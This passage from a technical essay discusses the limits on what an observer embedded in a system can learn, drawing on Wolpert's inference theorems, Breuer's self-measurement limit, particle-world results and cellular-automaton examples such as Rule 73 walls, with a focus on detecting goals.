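A limit on space also works because, as Rupe and Crutchfield note, a cellular automaton can run forever without repeating a configuration only on an infinite grid. A ring of 20 two-state cells has 2²⁰ configurations, so it must return to an earlier one within about a million steps, after which its whole future is known. The same argument applies to the 149-cell ring of the majority classifiers, but that ring has about 7 × 10⁴⁴ configurations, too many to check one by one.

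An analyst who can accept a small error can test a random sample of starts instead of every one. If 300 randomly chosen starts all reach the target within a set time, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all starts fail to do so, whatever the size of the grid. Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das tested their best evolved rule on 10,000 rows, which was enough to measure its accuracy of 0.775 to within about 0.01. A sample of that size would still have a 99% chance of missing a failure that affects one start in a million.

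## What can an observer inside the system not find out?

The people who tested the evolved majority classifiers were outside the rows of cells they tested, so they could read every cell at every step, store the recording on a separate computer and study it without changing any cell. Local causal states, ε-transducers and the tests for goals all assume an observer with at least some of these advantages. Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) point out in *The View from Within* that physicists, too, usually describe the world as if from outside, although every real observer is a physical system within it.

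An observer inside the system has none of these advantages. *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (2025) describes a minimal observer in a cellular automaton as a block of cells that monitors local states and changes them. Suppose 20 cells of the 149-cell ring form such an observer. A recording of 298 steps takes up 149 × 298 = 44,402 bits, but the observer can hold only 20. Storing just the starting row, from which the rule determines every later row, would still take 149 bits.

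Information also reaches the observer late. If influence travels one cell per step, a signal from ten cells away takes ten steps to reach the observer's cell, and the observer can't learn of it sooner. The observer may therefore get the information it needed to predict an event only when the event happens. It also can't observe a cell without interacting with it, and the interaction may change both the cell and the observer.

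### A question that no device can answer

Some limits hold whatever a world's rules are. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, found them by noting that in observing, predicting and remembering alike, something considers a question about the world and later gives an answer. The question and the answer are both events in that world, so they depend on how its history goes.

Let U be the set of all histories that the laws of a universe allow. An inference device is a pair of functions, each of which has a value in every history *u*:

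- The setup X(*u*) includes the question that the device considers.
- The conclusion Y(*u*) is 1 if the device answers yes and −1 if it answers no.

Let Γ(*u*) be the variable in question, such as the state of a lamp. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup *x* that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to γ?":

in every history with X(*u*) = *x*, Y(*u*) = 1 if Γ(*u*) = γ, and Y(*u*) = −1 otherwise

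Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a minimal example with three histories. If the variable is a lamp, the example looks like this:

| History | Question | Lamp | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Is the lamp lit? | lit | yes |
| *b* | Is the lamp dark? | lit | no |
| *c* | Is the lamp lit? | dark | no |

This device infers the state of the lamp, because its answer is right in every history. But the second question comes up only when the lamp is lit, so a device that always answered no to it would be just as accurate. Wolpert accepts that the definition is lenient and counts even answers that are right by accident. This makes the negative results stronger, since a device that fails this test would also fail a stricter one.

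Every device fails the test for some variable. For example, it fails when Γ is the device's own answer and the question is "Will you answer no?" Answering yes is wrong because the device has not answered no, and answering no is wrong because it has.

Wolpert calls this the first Laplace's demon theorem, after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that could calculate the world's whole future from its exact present state. More speed or memory would not help the device, nor would waiting until after the event or writing the correct value into its program, because the question is about whatever the device finally concludes. A second device might be able to answer the question, but combining the two would create a new device with another question that it could not answer.

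An observer inside a system cannot correctly predict an event if the system is physically arranged so that either prediction makes itself false. Suppose a detector on a Game of Life board has to predict whether a gate will open, and sends out a glider only if it predicts yes. If the glider jams the gate, and the gate opens whenever no glider arrives, every prediction is wrong. An outside analyst avoids this problem by keeping the prediction off the board.

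A second theorem concerns pairs of distinguishable devices, meaning that any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Suppose Bob has to answer "Is Alice's answer yes?" while Alice has to answer "Is Bob's answer no?"

| Bob's answer | Alice's answer | Who is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Alice |
| yes | no | Bob |
| no | yes | Bob |
| no | no | Alice |

One of them is always wrong, so two distinguishable devices cannot both infer each other.

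The two theorems rule out a single device that is certain to be right about everything, but they don't make any particular fact about the outside world impossible to find out. Wolpert proves that if the possible histories are countable, then for any variable with at least three values, some device infers it.

They also depend on that certainty. Wolpert describes a version with probabilities, in which a device scores 1 if it can always answer correctly and 0 if its best answers are right only half the time. He constructs two distinguishable devices whose scores for inferring each other can be as close to 1 as anyone likes. In one case, both score 0.98 because both devices are in the same setup in 94% of histories and the combinations that cause errors are rare. If each device instead has two setups and an independent fair coin flip chooses between them, the product of the two scores cannot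 exceed 1/4, so the devices could both score 0.5 but could not both score higher.

### Why a part cannot tell apart all states of the whole

In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) also showed a related limit, that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This is true of both classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or randomly.

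*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) outlines the argument. A measurement can inform an observer only by affecting the observer's own state. Two states of the whole that agree on the observer's part therefore look the same to the observer, and at least one such pair always exists. (The paper goes on to dispute Breuer's conclusion about quantum measurement, but it regards the classical case, which includes cellular automata, as obvious.)

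For example, suppose 8 cells of a 20-cell ring are the observer. The observer has 2⁸ = 256 possible states and the ring has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, so each state of the observer is compatible with 4,096 states of the ring. Each state of a 19-cell observer would still be compatible with two states of the ring. A 20-cell observer would be the whole ring, with nothing outside itself to observe.

This limit is less severe than it sounds because it concerns the exact present state, and an observer may still work out what another region was like a moment ago. It also covers all possible states, many of which may never occur. If most of the ring is in a regular domain, such as Rule 54's repeating 0001, the observer can describe that part with very little memory.

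Knowing the rule is also much easier than knowing the state. A computer built in Life could store Life's rule in a few sentences and still contain no information about most of the board. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, argues that any deterministic system capable of universal computation can contain a complete theory of itself, because a program can print its own complete description. He adds that no general method exists for finding such a theory from the inside.

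### Learning about particles with other particles

Gonda and colleagues work out how much an observer can learn about something other than itself in a toy world of classical particles, where the observer is also made of particles. Each particle has a position and a momentum, so an object with *n* particles has 2*n* variables. Particles interact by simple linear rules that are deterministic and reversible, including those for free motion and ideal springs. An observer can ignore some of the particles after an interaction.

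The observer's record is the value of some variable of its own particles. A complete record fixes every position and momentum in the observer, while a partial record fixes only half of them, such as all the positions. Gonda and colleagues separately vary what the observer knows beforehand about the particles it will measure with. This initial information can be complete, partial or absent. They assume the observer knows how the interaction works, but do not count this knowledge as part of the record.

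Suppose positions and momenta can only be 0, 1 or 2, and that sums wrap around, so 2 + 1 = 0. The object is one particle, with position *q* and momentum *p*. The observer's probe is another, with position *Q* and momentum *P*. One permitted interaction is:

```
new Q = Q + q        new P = P
new q = q            new p = p − P
```

If the observer knows that *Q* was 0, it can read the object's position, *q*, from the new *Q*. A second measurement would give the same result, because the interaction does not change the position. But the interaction does shift the object's momentum by *P*. An observer with a complete record can read *P*, but it does not know the original momentum, so it cannot work out the current one.

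Gonda and colleagues prove that no permitted interaction can do better if the measurement has to be repeatable, meaning that an immediate second measurement would give the same result. Even with a complete record of its own state, an observer with partial initial information can learn at most half of an object's variables in this way. The result resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, although nothing in this world is quantum. In *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (2024), the same three researchers found a similar limit for observers with partial records. That limit could have been due to the observers' ignorance of themselves, but the new proof shows that it remains even with complete self-knowledge.

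If the measurement doesn't have to be repeatable, this observer can learn everything about the object's past. The simplest way is to swap states, so that the probe takes on the object's position and momentum and the object takes on the probe's. The record then shows exactly what state the object was in before the swap, but the object is no longer in that state.

These are the limits for every combination, where "half" means at most half of the variables:

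| Initial information | Record | Object's past | Object's future | Both, by repeatable measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | partial | half | nothing | nothing |
| None | complete | everything | nothing | nothing |
| Partial | partial | half | half | half |
| Partial | complete | everything | everything | half |
| Complete | partial or complete | everything | everything | everything |

Gonda and colleagues conclude that prediction is more severely limited than retrodiction, which means working out the past. In the table, this difference appears only when the observer has no initial information. The reason is that such an observer has to allow for all 81 combinations of the object's 9 possible states and the probe's 9. A reversible interaction never turns two combinations into the same one, so all 81 are still possible afterwards, and each reading of the probe is compatible with all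 9 states of the object.

That argument applies to any world with reversible dynamics, but the Game of Life is not reversible. Many different Life boards lead to the same next board, so an observer there might make its surroundings predictable by clearing them, as an eater does when it destroys a glider.

They also found that an observer with a complete record and partial initial information can arrange to know an object's exact final state but cannot choose that state. The observer can fix at most half of the object's variables in advance. Kenton and colleagues' procedure for discovering agents assumes that an experimenter can set variables at will, so this observer could not always carry it out.

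These limits disappear if the initial information is complete and the observer is large enough. With a partial record, the observer needs at least twice as many particles as the object. Being inside the world therefore doesn't produce the limits by itself; the observer must also start without full knowledge of its own instruments. Gonda and colleagues leave the comparison with other kinds of physics to future work, so we cannot assume that the figure of one half applies to cellular automata.

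### Sealed rooms and lost pasts

In a cellular automaton, the rule determines which signals can reach an observer. In *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, Aaronson considers a world where someone can build walls that no signal crosses. No machinery outside a box made of such walls could ever detect a particle bouncing around inside it.

Some very simple automata have walls like this. The outcomes of Rule 73, from triple 111 down to 000, are 01001001. Under this rule, the block 0110 never changes, whatever is on either side of it. Two such blocks seal off the cells between them:

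```
step 0    0110 000 0110        0110 100 0110
step 1    0110 111 0110        0110 001 0110
step 2    0110 101 0110        0110 100 0110
step 3    0110 000 0110        0110 001 0110
```

The room on the left repeats every three steps and the room on the right every two. Anyone reading the whole row can see the difference, but an observer made of cells outside the walls could never discover it. Walls like these would prevent an observer from listing every agent in its world. They matter less if the observer only wants to know which agents could affect it, because nothing in a sealed room can.

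Information can also disappear without a wall. In Life, a lone live cell dies at once, and Aaronson notes that machinery some distance away could never detect that it had existed. Part of the evidence that a system is optimizing is that it reaches its target from many starting states, but an observer who arrives after a Life board has settled may be unable to find out its starting state.

In a physically universal automaton, by contrast, outside machinery can transform the contents of any finite region in any way. In Luke Schaeffer's example, as Aaronson explains it, particles move diagonally and behave differently only when three of them meet in a two-by-two square. Any finite pattern soon breaks up into four clouds that fly apart. Machinery around the region intercepts the clouds, decodes them into bits, performs the desired computation and sends back new clouds that form the desired contents.

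No region of Schaeffer's automaton can stay sealed off from its surroundings, but the automaton is an unpromising place to look for agents because a finite pattern left to itself eventually only drifts apart, and the slightest noise would ruin Schaeffer's machinery. Aaronson says it is still an open question whether more natural automata can be physically universal.

### Tests that change what they test

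Even when signals do get through, asking a question can destroy the answer. *Undecidability everywhere?* describes a machine with three states. An experimenter enters 1, 2 or 3 to ask whether the machine is in that state, and it outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. It then moves to the state that the experimenter named, as *Computational universes* explains. Suppose it starts in state 2:

| Question | Output | State afterwards |
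|---|---|---|
| Is it in state 1? | 0 (no) | 1 |
| Is it in state 2? | 0 (no) | 2 |

The second answer is no because the first question moved the machine to state 1. The experimenter knows that it started in state 2 or 3 but can never find out which. If all three states are equally likely at the start, the first question identifies the starting state only a third of the time.

*Computational universes* points out that the problem disappears if identical copies are available, since the experimenter can use a fresh copy for each question. Someone running a simulation can make copies by restarting it from a saved state, but an observer inside it may have only one specimen.

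A gentler test might help, but in an automaton whose cells are either 0 or 1, the smallest possible disturbance is changing one cell. Svozil notes that in classical physics an observer could in principle make the disturbance as small as it liked, for example by coupling a very light pendulum to a very heavy one.

A system that learns also learns from an observer's tests. For example, a firm, as an embedded observer of its rival, might cut its price to see whether the rival retaliates. If the rival used one of the pricing algorithms that Calvano and colleagues studied, the algorithm would react to the price cut. If it was still learning, the cut would also change its estimates of future profit.

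Suppose the rival's estimate for its usual price is 10, each test supplies a new value of 6, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first test lowers the estimate to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, and the seventh lowers it to 7.9. If the rival has another price with an estimate of 8, it now switches to that price, and the firm's record covers two different policies. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso avoided this problem by turning off learning before their further tests, but a competing firm could not turn off its rival's learning.

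An embedded observer also has difficulty intervening independently of the device it is testing. Holding a target still should show whether a device is following it or just changing in step with it. But in a deterministic automaton, earlier cells determine when the observer holds the target still, and those same cells may also send a signal to the device. A device that output 0 whenever it received this signal would appear to follow the target without ever responding to it. An outside experimenter can avoid this by choosing the moment with a coin flip unconnected to the board. Gonda and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot represent an observer's choice of which measurement to make.

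Edward Moore proved another limit on testing, which *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) discusses. For any machine and any finite set of experiments, some other machine would have given the same results. For example, a device that copies its input for 1,000 steps and then reverses it will pass any 999-step test of whether it always copies. Experiments can show that a machine has at least a certain number of states, but not that it has no more. This limit also applies to outside experimenters unless they can read the machine's design, as they usually can in a simulation.

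### Which limits matter for finding goals?

A detector does not need to know the full state of anything. Maudlin (2025) makes this point about physics in general in *Actual Physics, Observation, and Quantum Theory*. No scientist has ever had the complete description of the universe that Laplace imagined, but physicists can predict averages in a box of gas without knowing where each molecule is, and can predict that a cannonball and a musket ball released together will land together.

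Evidence of a goal can be just as coarse, so Breuer's limit hardly matters here. To judge whether the device described earlier really relights its lamp, an observer needs to see 19 disturbances. It could count them in five cells and the recoveries in another five, although it would need more cells to recognise a lit lamp.

The limit on particles could matter if a goal involved both an object's position and its momentum, such as bringing it to rest at a particular spot. An observer restricted to half the variables could not confirm both on the same occasion, but it could gather statistical evidence by checking the position on some occasions and the momentum on others.

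Several observers can also check one another. Maudlin argues that the positions and movements of medium-sized objects make good evidence because different people can verify them. Two detectors on the same board could compare their counts, and each could examine cells that the other contains but cannot fully record. Both could be right about a lamp, even though they could not both be certain of predicting each other's answers. Together they still could not distinguish every state of a world that contained them both, and neither could provide information about a room sealed off from both.

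An observer inside the system may still gain statistical knowledge where theorems rule out certainty, but more data will not recover a past that left no trace, and repeated tests can mislead if each one changes the candidate. The second problem is serious because a test for a goal has to show what the candidate would do in different circumstances. An outside experimenter can save the system's state, change one thing and run it again. An embedded observer has to wait for suitable circumstances or create them, and by then its earlier tests may have changed the candidate. If the candidate is one of a kind and learns quickly, the observer may never be able to repeat an experiment.

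The observer's conclusion can also interfere. If a candidate can detect that conclusion and respond to it, the observer may be in the same position as the detector at the gate. An observer studying its own goals is especially vulnerable to this problem, because reaching a conclusion may change what it does next.

To avoid such interference, the observer has to keep its conclusions from reaching the candidate. A Rule 73 wall would do this, but it would also block the evidence the observer needs. A one-way barrier would be better because it would let signals pass from the candidate to the observer but not back. Under some rules, signals travel in only one direction everywhere. If every cell copies its left neighbour, for example, signals travel only to the right, so an observer can monitor everything to its left without affecting it. But every pattern in such a system moves right unchanged,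 so there would be nothing worth monitoring.
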